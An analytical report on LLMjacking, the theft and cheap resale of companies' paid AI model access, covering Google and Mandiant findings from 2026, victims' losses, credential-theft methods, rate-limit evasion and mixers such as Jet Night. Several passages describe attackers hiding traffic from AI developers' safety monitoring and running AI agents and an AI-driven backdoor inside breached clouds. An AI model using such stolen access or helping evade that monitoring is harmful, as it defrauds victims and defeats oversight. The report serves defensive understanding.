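# Stolen AI Model Access and Its Cheap Resale in Google's November 2026 Threat Report

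## How AI access is sold, why it is stolen, and what Google reported

Criminals steal companies' paid access to AI models and resell it well below the normal price. In the first large campaign of this kind, sellers asked 40 to 60 percent less than retail, according to Techzine. Google's security teams have followed the theft through 2026 and link it to automated hacking. In one break-in, they found an intruder running AI agents at the victim's expense.

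The theft is usually called LLMjacking. It means using someone else's paid access to large language models (LLMs, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) without permission, so that the owner gets the bill. The victim's staff can keep using the models as usual, so the first sign of the theft may be an invoice.

### What customers pay for

The strongest AI models need clusters of graphics chips that very few customers own, so customers send requests to someone else's machines and pay for the answers. AI access is the ability to send those requests through an account, a key or a cloud service.

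The simplest form of AI access is a monthly subscription. A person logs in, pays a fixed fee and gets an allowance of use. A thief who takes over the account can use up the allowance, but the owner loses little else, because the fee does not rise with use.

Companies that build AI into their own software usually pay by usage instead. Their programs send requests through an API (application programming interface, a channel for programs rather than people), and the model's developer charges for each token the model receives or produces. A token is a small unit of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. A customer-support tool that handles ten times its usual number of questions in December costs roughly ten times as much that month, because no flat fee caps the bill.

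Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell access to AI models through their cloud platforms. They host models from several developers alongside servers and storage, and put all the charges on one bill. This gives thieves many more targets, because a company that has never used AI may still have a cloud account on which an intruder can enable the models. In *LLMjacking*, a history of the crime for the cloud security company Sysdig, Morin (2026) noted that attackers began with models the victim already used and later tried to enable new ones.

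A customer can also rent graphics chips by the hour and install an open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download and run on a suitable machine. The customer then pays for compute (processing capacity) even when the model is idle. The model's developer doesn't check the account or see the requests.

What a thief takes, in most of these cases, is something that proves a request comes from a paying customer:

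- An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request and that tells the provider which account to charge. Whoever holds the string can normally use it, with no password and no second check by phone. Programmers leave keys in configuration files and published code more often than they should.
- A service account is an identity that a cloud customer creates for a program instead of a person. It carries its own permissions, which may include calling AI models. No employee logs in with it day to day, so nobody is likely to notice that it has started working nights.
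- A session credential is the proof of login that a browser or program stores after the user has signed in. A thief who copies it can carry on the session without knowing the password, and usually without passing the second check either.

An account's value to a thief also depends on its quota, the limit a provider sets on its use, such as tokens per minute or the number of graphics chips. Providers tend to give established customers higher quotas than new ones, which makes a large company's key worth more to a thief than a hobbyist's. A customer, or an intruder with enough control over the account, can also request an increase.

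### Why thieves want it

A thief can copy an AI access key from a firm in São Paulo and use it from a laptop on another continent, with nothing to ship or store. Usage-based billing also helps the thief. The provider normally supplies the service first and charges for it later, so a stolen key can be used heavily before anyone at the victim company looks at the total. Customers who pay in advance or set hard spending limits are less exposed.

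The third attraction is that a stolen key hides who is using it. Developers close accounts they catch being used for harm, so a hacker who signs up under a real or false name has to keep opening new ones. Requests sent with a stolen key appear under a legitimate customer's name, and if several users share a pool of keys, the developer has an even harder time telling who is doing what. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of May 11 said that API gateways, programs that gather many keys behind a single address, could in the wrong hands "mask individual traffic patterns from safety monitoring".

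People may buy stolen AI access to save money or to hide from the developer's safety staff, and a buyer may have only one of these motives. Someone who wants a half-price coding assistant has no need to hide, and a hacker who does might be willing to pay full price. A thriving market in stolen access is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the buyers are hackers.

Morin also warned that the harm may go beyond the bill, because companies increasingly connect models to their files and databases. A thief who gets into those connections may reach the company's data as well as the model, and anyone who buys the access from the thief may use that data for their own purposes.

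### The comparison with cryptojacking

LLMjacking is named after cryptojacking, an older crime in which an intruder uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In both crimes, the criminal makes money while the victim pays the bill, and Morin called LLMjacking "the new cryptomining". However, the victim's bill grows at very different speeds in the two crimes.

A cryptojacker has to run machines in the victim's account. Suppose a server with powerful graphics chips rents for $50 an hour. Running it day and night costs the victim $1,200 a day, however heavily the mining software uses it. To cost the victim $100,000 a day, the intruder would have to start more than 80 such servers, get past the quota on each type of chip, and hope that nobody notices the new servers.

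A thief with an API key sends requests to a shared fleet of machines that the provider already runs, so the thief doesn't have to start any. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, $100,000 buys ten billion tokens, or about seven million a minute for a whole day. No single person could read or type that fast, but programs that send requests in parallel can reach that rate if the quota allows it. A reseller can also put many paying users on the same key at once, each adding to the bill with no further work by the thief.

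The theft also leaves different signs. Mining keeps the victim's own processors busy, which monitoring software can detect. Requests sent with a stolen key run on the provider's hardware, so the evidence is in usage records and billing pages, which a security team may not watch. This supports Morin's advice to treat sudden jumps in AI spending as a security matter and have finance and security staff review them together. Sysdig has a commercial reason to give this advice because it sells this kind of monitoring, but the reasoning is sound.

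One form of LLMjacking resembles the older crime of mining cryptocurrency on hijacked cloud accounts. The intruder rents graphics chips on the victim's account to run an open-weight model. As with mining, the account is billed by the hour, and the intruder needs machines and quotas.

### From estimate to invoice

Sysdig's researchers coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024, after watching attackers with stolen cloud credentials check which AI services a victim had enabled and then try to use them. They estimated that such an attack could cost a victim $46,000 a day, and later raised the figure to more than $100,000 as more expensive models came out. Both are worst-case estimates, based on a thief running the account at its limits around the clock.

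According to Morin's history, attackers next put a relay in front of several compromised accounts, so that users could reach the models without seeing the stolen credentials. They added DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, to their targets within days of its release. By early 2026 researchers had described a campaign called Operation Bizarre Bazaar, whose operators scanned the internet for unprotected AI systems, tested what they found and sold the access through an underground marketplace. Morin called it the first LLMjacking operation with clear evidence of both a marketplace and the people behind it.

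The worst-case figures have since appeared on real bills. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reported that investigators working for Google had seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. Other accounts of the same findings describe larger or faster losses. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) put the top loss at a million dollars, which is possible if a theft runs for ten days at that rate or if one victim fared much worse than the rest. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* described $100,000 bills "in minutes". That is hard to believe as a general description, because at $10 per million tokens, spending $100,000 in ten minutes would take a billion tokens a minute. The single-day figure is safer to rely on.

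Even that figure describes bad cases, because companies call in outside investigators when a loss is large or puzzling. A business that spots a $300 overcharge and replaces the key would not be in the sample. Google's cases show that losses of this size happen, but they can't be used to estimate a typical loss.

### What Google reported, from May to November 2026

Two Google teams did most of this work. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks hackers and their methods, partly by watching for misuse of Google's Gemini models, and Mandiant investigates break-ins for clients. GTIG publishes a regular survey called the AI Threat Tracker. Three issues of the survey and a separate report on LLMjacking are relevant to stolen access.

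In the May 11 issue, GTIG described hackers who wanted large amounts of AI use without paying or giving their names. It mostly documented abuse of sign-ups and trial offers rather than theft from companies. UNC6201, a China-linked group, had tried to use a program that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. (UNC is Google's label for a cluster of activity that it has not yet tied to an established group.) UNC5673, which mainly targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts and shares the cost. GTIG mentioned resale only as a possibility, writing that such software "could enable the reselling of unauthorized API access".

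Another chapter of the same issue covers the theft of keys. In late March a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for planting malicious code in several widely used software projects. One was LiteLLM, which handles keys to several AI providers because companies use it to connect their programs to all of them at once. GTIG thought the incident could lead to "considerable exposure of AI API secrets", and it expected those keys to be used for further intrusion. The thieves made money from the campaign's stolen credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups. GTIG did not report anyone using the stolen keys to sell cheap AI access.

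The May issue also showed attackers handing more of the work to AI. A suspected China-linked group targeted a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform with agentic attack frameworks, in which models plan and carry out steps of an intrusion using hacking tools. Android malware called PROMPTSPY sent descriptions of the phone's screen to Gemini and acted on the replies. Its operators could replace the Gemini API keys remotely while the malware was running, which suggests they expected to lose keys. GTIG did not identify the source of those keys.

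The next issue, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of September 8, made theft of access its central topic. Its main case was an April break-in. According to SecurityBrief, the intruder entered a company's cloud environment with an exposed credential for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, then turned on AI services, started machines and requested a higher quota of graphics hardware. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* added that the intruder had installed agent frameworks there.

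Of Google's findings up to September, this case comes closest to combining stolen access with AI agents. It is still quite different from what a buyer of resold access would do, because the intruder seems to have broken in and used the account directly, without a reseller. An agent framework can also do ordinary work as well as hacking, and the press accounts do not mention any target that the agents attacked.

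In a second case, with a clearer motive, GTIG reported that open-weight models, which are free to download, were being run inside compromised cloud environments. It suspects that UNC6508, a group with alleged links to China, was responsible. According to SiliconANGLE, the group did this to keep its requests away from the monitoring that commercial developers do.

The September issue also reported that malware had begun to search for configuration files that can expose paid API access, and that marketplace prices for credentials had more than doubled during 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. Techzine reported that the average price per AI account had doubled. Prices could have risen because demand was outrunning supply or because sellers were offering better accounts.

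The most direct link between stolen keys and automated attacks came in October from outside Google. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the security company Bitsight had found stolen API keys powering an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums.

Google returned to the subject on November 2 with *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) and Mandiant. The report draws on Mandiant's work for victims across several cloud and AI providers. According to Sugue, the victims were in North America, South America and Asia Pacific, in the finance, retail, technology and transportation industries. The report gave actual charges resulting from the crime and linked them to underground markets where people seek credentials for language models. TechRadar noted that thieves use the stolen access to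 run their own AI workloads and to set up proxy services, which pass other people's requests through the victim's account.

Two weeks later, on November 16, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". The subtitle refers to AI systems acting autonomously. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that Google's analysts had found a system they called exploit_agent, which finds software flaws and uses them to attack with no human involved at any stage. Otto wrote that Google's earlier trackers had mostly described people using AI to speed up work that they still directed.

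The only detail relevant to stolen access in Otto's account of the November 16 findings is an instruction in a configuration file, written in Russian, to enter API keys for "auto-exploitation" there and not in a chat. Otto did not report where the keys came from or mention resale, so the account does not show that resellers supplied exploit_agent. The evidence that Google has found a market in stolen AI access comes from the September 8 and November 2 reports. A key in that file could have come from the operators' own paid account, a theft or a reseller, and the software would have worked the same way with any of them.

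## What investigators found inside breached companies

In 2026, Mandiant's incident responders, whom companies call in after a break-in, handled LLMjacking cases in four industries across the Americas and Asia Pacific. The victims used various cloud and AI providers, so a flaw in one provider's product can't explain the thefts.

### What the thefts cost

Besides the charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, Google and Mandiant reported that charges at some companies reached $1 million "before access was revoked", so the $1 million is a running total. The passage is quoted in The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). In its one-line summary of the report, Google Threat Intelligence Group put the cost to victims at "hundreds of thousands", which suggests that million-dollar totals were high even among its own cases.

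Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, responded to cases in which thieves picked up credentials that a company had accidentally exposed. The charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone discovered and contained the theft. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) describes a loss of nearly $1 million in almost the same words. Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, wrote that a reseller in Google's report had passed nearly $1 million in costs to one victim. None of these accounts names the victim, so some of them may describe the same company.

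Smaller thefts can do more harm when the victim is small. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, relayed news reports about a three-person software team in Mexico that normally spent $180 a month. Thieves used the team's Google Cloud key to run up more than $82,000 in charges in 48 hours, about 38 years of its usual bills, and the team faced possible bankruptcy.

| Victim | Fraudulent charges | Period | Source |
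|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile app developer | over $120 | one day | KPMG |
| Software architect | $25,000 | found on opening a bill in April | Okta |
| Three-person team in Mexico | over $82,000 | 48 hours | KPMG |
| Victims of a group called UNC6993 | over $100,000 | "quickly" | TechRadar |
| Non-profit that evaluates AI | about $600,000 | three weeks | Duggan |
| Unit 42 client or clients | nearly $1 million | until discovery | Unit 42 |

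The size of a loss can depend as much on how long the theft goes unnoticed as on how fast the thief spends. The non-profit lost about $29,000 a day on average, less than a third of the loss on the worst day Google reported, but the theft went on for three weeks. The app developer, who normally paid five to seven cents a day, acted quickly and lost little.

### From a stolen credential to a revoked key

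Intruders most often got in with an exposed or stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key, an employee's login, a session credential or a GitHub credential. One group collected companies' AI keys from public GitHub pages. In other cases, intruders took over employees' cloud identities and used a program to generate new access keys, which got them past the second login check. Google also listed AI servers left open to the internet, according to Duggan. Anyone who finds such a server may be able to send it requests without a key.

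The Hacker News contrasted these thefts with a more minor abuse, in which people get a company's customer-support chatbot to write code for them. They also use someone else's AI for free, but only as fast as the chat window allows, while a thief with a key can send requests directly to the model.

A thief needs to check that a key works before using or selling it. The group that searched GitHub did this by using each key to request a single token of output from the model. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that output costs a thousandth of a cent, too little to trigger a spending alert. The victim's detection tools also missed these checks, according to Marc David's *LLMjacking: Why Cheap Unlimited AI Is a Red Flag* (2026), a security engineer's reading of Google's report.

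A stolen key to a single AI service normally lets a thief do little more than send requests to that service, so the thief can start using it heavily right away. A stolen cloud credential may give access to much more. In the breaches Mandiant investigated, intruders searched the victims' code, access logs and databases for further credentials, and mapped which services were running in which regions. Some used one service account's permissions to issue themselves temporary credentials for a more powerful account. They also took database passwords and other companies' API keys from the digital vaults where victims stored them.

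Some attackers targeted the software companies use to manage their AI keys. Duggan wrote that Google had listed a flaw that attackers used to give an ordinary key administrator powers in LiteLLM, the program TeamPCP poisoned in March. An administrator of such a program may control access to every AI provider the company uses.

Once an intruder has copied the company's passwords, the AI bill may be the smaller problem, because the intruder can come back after the company replaces the AI key. David noted that intruders also created their own accounts and keys to keep their access.

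The intruder can then prepare the account for heavy use. Unit 42 found that thieves with a privileged developer's account could create API keys, turn on models, remove billing limits, and switch off logging and the alerts that warn of unusual use. But thieves don't always need this preparation. In the cases that cost nearly a million dollars, they connected the exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes of stealing them.

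The charges continue until the victim or the provider revokes the credentials. Unit 42 explained that many providers don't limit how many tokens an account can use, because customers don't want their work to stop halfway. If a provider bills monthly and nobody checks usage in between, a theft that starts just after one invoice can go unnoticed for about four weeks. Okta's software architect discovered the theft when he opened his bill.

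Security staff may have seen nothing wrong. Business Standard (2026) pointed out that neither a request to an AI model nor a login with a valid credential is suspicious in itself. Misuse shows up in patterns of activity, such as a sudden rise in requests, requests from an unfamiliar region, or use of a model that the company doesn't normally use.

### Bills for AI that the victim never turned on

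In several of Mandiant's cases, intruders used stolen cloud keys to turn on AI services that the victim had never activated, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Gemini API. Charges billed to the victim mounted in what Google called "minutes or hours", according to David. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reported that thieves were already trying this two years earlier.

They could do this because one cloud account can buy many services. A company that signed up years ago to store files has already given the provider its payment details, so turning on an AI service may take a few clicks and the right permission, with no new contract. The provider's system checks whether the credential carries that permission, but it can't detect that the person using it doesn't work for the company.

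Google's report, as quoted by TechRadar, described an attacker who signed victims' accounts up for pay-as-you-go agreements, chose premium models and began sending requests in bulk. This would have looked to the provider like a customer placing a large order.

A company with no AI services may miss such a theft because it may have no AI budget to exceed and nobody assigned to watch AI spending, even though any AI charge should stand out as wrong. A company that uses AI every day at least knows roughly what a normal week costs.

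A company can also turn on an AI service without realising that strangers already have a key to it. KPMG described a default setting in Google Cloud that can give old API keys, made for services such as Maps, access to Gemini as soon as someone enables Gemini. Web developers have often put Maps keys in public web pages because a visitor's browser needs one to load the map. A key that was fairly safe to publish can therefore give strangers access to a paid AI model, even if nobody has changed the key in years.

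Duggan mentioned another variation, from cases he had covered in October. The attackers linked their own cloud projects to victims' billing accounts and ran a model in those projects at the victims' expense. A project holds a customer's machines and services, and its costs go to the billing account linked to it. If the attackers control the project, the victim's own systems may show no unusual activity, so the bill may be the only clue.

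### UNC6993 and the intruder who watched the bill

UNC6993 used two different methods to break in. In one, it found a misconfigured service account key on a victim's cloud machine and used it to reach an AI service. According to Google, the group then tried to create more API keys and turn on related services in victims' cloud projects, "quickly accumulating over $100,000 in billing charges". Extra keys help a thief because they may keep working after the victim cancels the first one.

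UNC6993's other method targeted people who used AI services, through a web page that posed as a portal for joining a group of AI users. The page sent visitors to the AI service's real website and got them to copy back a block of data that contained their session credential, so UNC6993 needed no password.

This is harder to recognise than an ordinary fake login page because users learn to check the address before typing a password, and here the address was genuine. The request to paste data into another site was unusual, but people may accept it if they think it is part of joining. The bait may have appealed especially to people looking for shared or cheap AI access, so some victims may also have been potential customers for stolen access.

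The charges of more than $100,000 came from the API keys. The fake portal may have brought in much less per victim, especially from people on fixed monthly plans.

A second intruder, the one who had signed victims up to pay-as-you-go agreements, ran into providers' limits on how fast a customer can send requests. Google did not name this intruder in the passage TechRadar quoted. To get around the limits, the intruder repeatedly created service accounts, used them briefly and deleted them, a method the report called "burn and rotate". This would also have made the theft harder to stop, since a defender who traced the requests to one account might find that it no longer existed.

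Meanwhile, the intruder kept checking the provider's billing pages to see how much the victim owed. Google described this as monitoring the financial impact and gave no further motive in the quoted passage. A thief might want to know how close the charges were to a level that would alert someone, or how much a paying customer had used the account.

TechRadar described another attacker, who used a victim's cloud to host a public gateway to several leading AI models, all relabelled with an invented brand name. The attacker also installed a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder control a machine. The backdoor sent its instructions to an AI model, which turned them into commands that the backdoor then ran on the machine. So at least one LLMjacker was also using AI to operate inside a victim's systems, though the attacker had already broken in and the backdoor doesn't show an attack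 on anyone else.

### Stolen model access and stolen compute

Google's report summed up the aims of LLMjacking as "token proxying, automated model streaming and GPU hardware provisioning", as Muncaster quoted it. This means thieves pass other people's requests through the victim's account, run large automated jobs on the victim's models, or rent graphics chips in the victim's name. Renting chips gives a thief only computing power, so the thief must still supply a model. The other two aims require only model access, because the provider already runs the model.

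In April, an intruder broke into a company through an exposed GitHub credential, in a case Google described in September. Many companies let GitHub install new versions of their software directly in the cloud, so a GitHub credential can give access to much more than code. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reported that the intruder turned on AI services, started machines and set up tools for reaching models, and wanted the extra graphics hardware to keep the unauthorised AI work going.

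The AI services gave the intruder access to models that the cloud provider hosts, while the machines with graphics chips could run open-weight models. Google's published account doesn't establish why the intruder wanted both. The intruder might have planned to sell access and wanted to offer customers more choice, or might have had a large job to run and taken whatever was available.

Google's November report described another case that began with a GitHub credential. The intruder read the company's private code and then exploited a suspected flaw in a web application running in its cloud. The two descriptions are similar enough that they could refer to the same break-in, but the press coverage doesn't link them.

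Model access is easier for most thieves to steal than compute, because using stolen compute means managing machines and quotas, as in cryptojacking. Model access is also the only way to use the strongest models, because their developers don't release the model files.

Running an open-weight model on stolen compute gives attackers privacy, because the model's developer never sees the requests. The cloud company can see that a machine is busy but doesn't normally read what it is processing.

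An espionage group may value that privacy more than the quality of the model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), UNC6508, which Google suspects of running open-weight models in victims' clouds, has spent years targeting academic, medical and military research institutions. Open-weight models are less useful to a reseller, because customers who want a leading commercial model won't pay much for an older one they could download themselves.

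The two kinds of theft therefore leave investigators with different evidence. When model access is stolen, the usage bill shows the number of tokens and often the name of the model, and the provider may be able to examine the requests. When compute is stolen, the bill shows how many hours the machines ran. Much of the remaining evidence is on those machines and may disappear if the intruder deletes them.

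### How far the cases can be trusted

Responders' findings are stronger evidence than Sysdig's worst-case estimates because Mandiant worked with companies that had received the charges. Logs can show which credential an intruder used and what they did with it, and the invoice shows the amount. Unit 42, which works for a competitor of Google's, described much the same pattern. Mandiant and Unit 42 both sell security services and gain from alarming potential customers, but neither needs to exaggerate a figure that clients can check on their own bills.

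The findings give little indication of how common the crime is. Duggan, who read the whole report, noted that Google gave no number of incidents or victims and no total loss, and that its figures came from large cases it had chosen to show. "Multiple incidents" could mean five or fifty, so multiplying the worst losses by a guessed number of victims would not produce a reliable total.

Mandiant's cases leave out small losses, thefts that nobody notices, and victims who can't afford outside help. A three-person team with a $180 monthly bill probably couldn't afford it. A thief who adds two percent to a large company's AI bill could go undetected for a very long time, because the company's own use varies by more than that. There may therefore be more thefts than the cases suggest.

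The list of regions also needs caution. Europe's absence from one set of cases doesn't show that thieves leave European companies alone. SiliconANGLE reported that Mandiant had handled extortion cases in North America and Europe involving stolen AI models and code.

The responders' evidence is weakest on how the stolen access was used. A bill can show that someone sent half a million requests in an afternoon, but not whether they came from students writing essays or a program looking for software flaws. Cloud customers often don't store the text of their requests, and an intruder with enough permissions can turn logging off. If the requests passed through a resale service, the victim's records may show only the service's address.

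## What resellers offer and how the prices are possible

Google's analysts also studied the sellers by reading the forums and storefronts where people advertise cheap AI access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's AI Threat Tracker of February 12, 2026 drew on English- and Russian-language forums and described a "thriving black market" in resold access and hijacked keys. By November the group had a name for the resellers' services and had examined one closely.

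### How a stolen key reaches a subscriber

Google's November report, quoted by Muncaster, described a "division of labor" between criminals who break in and steal credentials and those who run the gateways that use them to sell access. Google calls these gateways LLM mixers and, according to David, defines them as illicit services that "proxy, aggregate, and resell unauthorized LLM access to underground subscribers".

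The arrangement suits both sides. A thief who is good at breaking into cloud accounts may not want to run a subscription business, while a reseller needs a steady supply of keys and doesn't much care which companies they come from. Both need to act quickly, because a key becomes worthless as soon as its owner cancels it.

A mixer's operator loads many stolen keys into a gateway program, which offers them to customers as a single service at one address. Each customer gets a new key that works only with the gateway. When a customer's program sends a request, the gateway checks the customer's account, picks one of the stolen keys and uses it to forward the request to the AI provider. The gateway then returns the answer and records the customer's usage.

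Pooling stolen keys makes unreliable access easier to sell. A single key can stop working at any moment, and the provider limits how fast anyone can use it. With fifty keys, the gateway can switch to another when one fails, and customers may notice only a short delay. The operator could also spread requests across enough keys that no victim's bill rises sharply, though the size of the bills in Google's cases suggests that some operators don't do this.

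The gateway also hides subscribers from the provider, which sees only the mixer's server, and hides the stolen keys from subscribers, who might otherwise copy one and stop paying. But subscribers have to trust the criminal operator, who can read everything that passes through, including any passwords or private code in their requests.

Little of this requires special software. Matt Lenhard, who first encountered this kind of fraud as an engineer on an AI gateway, studied Chinese resale services known as relays or transfer stations. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026), he found that almost all the services he examined ran on one of two free programs, One API and New API. Companies also use these programs legitimately, to share their AI accounts among staff and track spending. New API includes a payment system, so a new reseller's main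 problem is getting AI access to sell.

Attackers can also steal keys from the gateways. Google reported in February that attackers regularly took keys from badly secured installations of both programs, which are popular with people living under national censorship. A single break-in may yield a whole pool of keys, whether the gateway's owner bought or stole them.

### Jet Night and the half-million calls

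Jet Night, the mixer that Google described in most detail, advertises unlimited use of leading AI models for about $60 a month. A legitimate plan costs $100 to $250, according to *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026), so the discount is 40 to 76 percent. Duggan added that Jet Night posts outage notices on the messaging service Telegram, much as a small legitimate internet company might.

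Google also linked Jet Night to a case in which someone used stolen access to make more than 500,000 calls (separate requests to a model) in less than eight hours, or more than 17 a second. The calls left the victim with nearly $1 million in token charges.

The press accounts disagree about who made the calls. Duggan wrote that Jet Night made them, while Tredger wrote that Google's researchers had linked the service to an actor who made them. David also described a single threat actor. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in 8 hours"), attributed the calls to an attacker and wrote that, by Google's estimate, the costs reached the victim through Jet Night. Tredger's more cautious version leaves open whether the actor ran the service, supplied it with keys or was one of its customers.

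The number of calls is consistent with the actor being either the gateway's operator or a customer. If the actor ran the gateway, the calls could have come from many subscribers. A thousand people would have needed to make only 500 calls each, which is not many for coding assistants that call a model repeatedly during one task. If the actor was a customer, one person's software may have made all the calls.

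The charges average just under $2 a call. At the illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, $2 buys 200,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel. A program that sends a large body of code with every request can use that many, but that is a high average across half a million calls.

The charges may also have built up over a longer period than the calls. If they had all come from those eight hours, the victim would have lost about $125,000 an hour. Google would then have known of a loss of nearly $1 million in a single day, yet the daily figure it published was "exceeding $100,000". The eight hours therefore seem more likely to have been one busy stretch of a longer theft, in which case the average call cost less than $2.

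Google's claim that Jet Night relies on stolen keys is fairly cautious. Tredger and David both wrote that GTIG "believes" this, and Tredger reasoned that the service would need stolen keys to operate profitably. That is an inference from the price, and the link to the theft supports it. The outage notices are also consistent with stolen keys, since a mixer would have trouble whenever victims cancelled their keys, but legitimate services have outages too. None of the accounts describes an inspection of Jet Night's whole stock of keys, so some could have come from elsewhere.

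### The 97 percent discount

Other sellers advertised much lower prices, which John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, discussed in an interview that the Financial Times published on September 26. Google's researchers had found access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models on dark-web markets at discounts of up to 97 percent, according to *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a report on the interview by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The most expensive ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, and a $200 subscription would cost $6 at that discount.

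Hultquist also said some sellers guaranteed access, promising a free replacement login if the AI company banned the first one. 龙玥's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a second Chinese account of the interview, reported the same discount and guarantee. Both accounts rely on the same newspaper interview, so they confirm what Hultquist told the paper but aren't separate evidence about the market.

A replacement guarantee like this suggests that bans are common enough to worry buyers, and that the seller has spare accounts or expects to get them cheaply. If a buyer pays $6 for a month and the provider bans the account once a week, the seller has to supply about four logins and makes money only if they cost less than $1.50 each. A dishonest seller can also promise replacements and then stop answering messages, and the buyer can hardly complain to the police.

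Discounts from different sellers are hard to compare because they don't all start from the same price. Jet Night's discount of 40 to 76 percent comes from comparing one monthly plan with another. A heavy user who would otherwise pay by the token can save much more. If a Jet Night subscriber used $2,000 worth of tokens in a month, the $60 fee would be a discount of 97 percent. A light user who needed only $30 worth would pay less by buying them legitimately.

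| Offer | Discount | Compared with | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet Night's unlimited plan | 40% to 76% | legitimate monthly plans | Tredger (prices) |
| Dark-web listings seen by Google | up to 97% | official prices | IT之家 |
| Ten Chinese relays | 94% to 98% | official list prices | Lenhard |
| An offer of direct relays sent to a startup founder | 40% to 50% | official list prices | Lenhard |

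The figures for the ten relays are medians for each service, so they describe those sellers better than an "up to" figure would. But these ten relays offered the largest discounts of the 49 listed.

Lenhard found a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, which he wrongly described as about 13 cents of usage for each dollar spent. He mixed up the two currencies and inverted the ratio. At the exchange rate IT之家 used in September, 425 yuan is about $63, so each dollar would buy roughly $53 of credit. That 98 percent discount is in line with the cheapest relays in his ranking.

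### What a reseller pays for

A reseller with stolen keys pays for the keys (or the work of stealing them), the gateway, and replacements when keys fail, but not for tokens, which are normally the largest cost of offering AI access.

Suppose a service has 1,000 subscribers who each pay $60 a month and use tokens worth $300 at official prices. The service takes in $60,000 a month. A reseller who paid official prices would owe $300,000 for the tokens and quickly go out of business. A reseller with stolen keys would make a profit as long as its other costs were below $60,000.

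This also explains how a seller can offer unlimited use. An honest company that charges a flat fee has to set limits, or hope that light users make up for heavy ones, because each extra token costs it money. For a mixer, the main drawback of a heavy user is that they use up keys faster. The operator may still limit how fast customers can send requests, even if it advertises unlimited use.

The longer a stolen key works, the less it costs the reseller per day. Hultquist thought conditions favoured thieves for now, because companies that have just adopted AI don't yet know how much they will need. A sudden rise in use may look like staff using the new tools more. As companies learn what a normal month costs, they should notice thefts sooner, and resellers would have to replace keys more often.

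The seller may earn far less than the victim loses. The nearly $1 million in charges linked to Jet Night equals about 16,700 monthly subscriptions at $60. Nothing in Google's published findings suggests that the service had that many customers. If it had 300, for example, it would have taken in $18,000 that month, and each dollar of revenue would have cost the victim about $55.

Adding up victims' bills would therefore greatly overstate the size of the criminal business. It would also overstate the sales AI companies lose to it, since many people who use $2,000 worth of tokens for $60 would use far fewer at full price. But even a small business can do a lot of damage, because the operator has no reason to save tokens that someone else pays for.

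### What buyers actually get

A low price may also mean the product isn't as advertised. Xanthorox, a toolkit sold on underground forums, was advertised as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that could write malware and phishing messages by itself. A self-hosted model would run on the seller's own machines, out of reach of the safety teams at Google or OpenAI, and hackers might well pay extra for that.

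Google's analysts found that Xanthorox had no model of its own. They reported in February that its makers had combined several open-source programs and connected them to commercial AI products, including Gemini. Customers who thought they were avoiding the large AI companies were sending at least some of their requests to one. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to the service.

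Google discussed Xanthorox alongside the black market in keys and noted that anyone who wants to misuse commercial models on a large scale needs a supply of keys. It did not say that Xanthorox ran on stolen ones, and the operators could themselves have opened the projects that Google shut down. The case is good evidence that underground sellers lie about their models, but it is weak evidence of where they get their access.

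Resellers can also advertise an expensive model and pass requests to a cheaper one, and a customer who asks for a short email may never notice. The best test of this is *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which studied services that openly offer unofficial access. It calls them shadow APIs and identified 17 that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. The most popular one had more than 5,900 citations and 58,000 GitHub stars (a kind of public bookmark) by December 2025.

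The researchers compared three of the services with the official ones. They tested how useful the answers were, how the models behaved on safety tests, and whether each model was the one advertised. To check the model's identity, they used fingerprinting, which looks for patterns in the answers that can identify a model. They found widespread differences in behaviour, and the fingerprints from some of the channels they tested were consistent with false claims about the model.

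Three services are too few to show how often resellers cheat, and different behaviour alone doesn't prove a swap, because a relay might shorten requests or add its own instructions. The study didn't test Jet Night or other mixers, which may have less reason to cheat while their stolen keys work, since the best model costs them no more per token than the worst. But a reseller who pays for tokens saves money on every request sent to a cheaper model. Some of the lowest prices may therefore come from secretly substituting cheaper models, without any stolen keys.

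The 187 papers also show that many customers of these services were academics who wanted to run experiments. Some of them may have published results from the wrong model.

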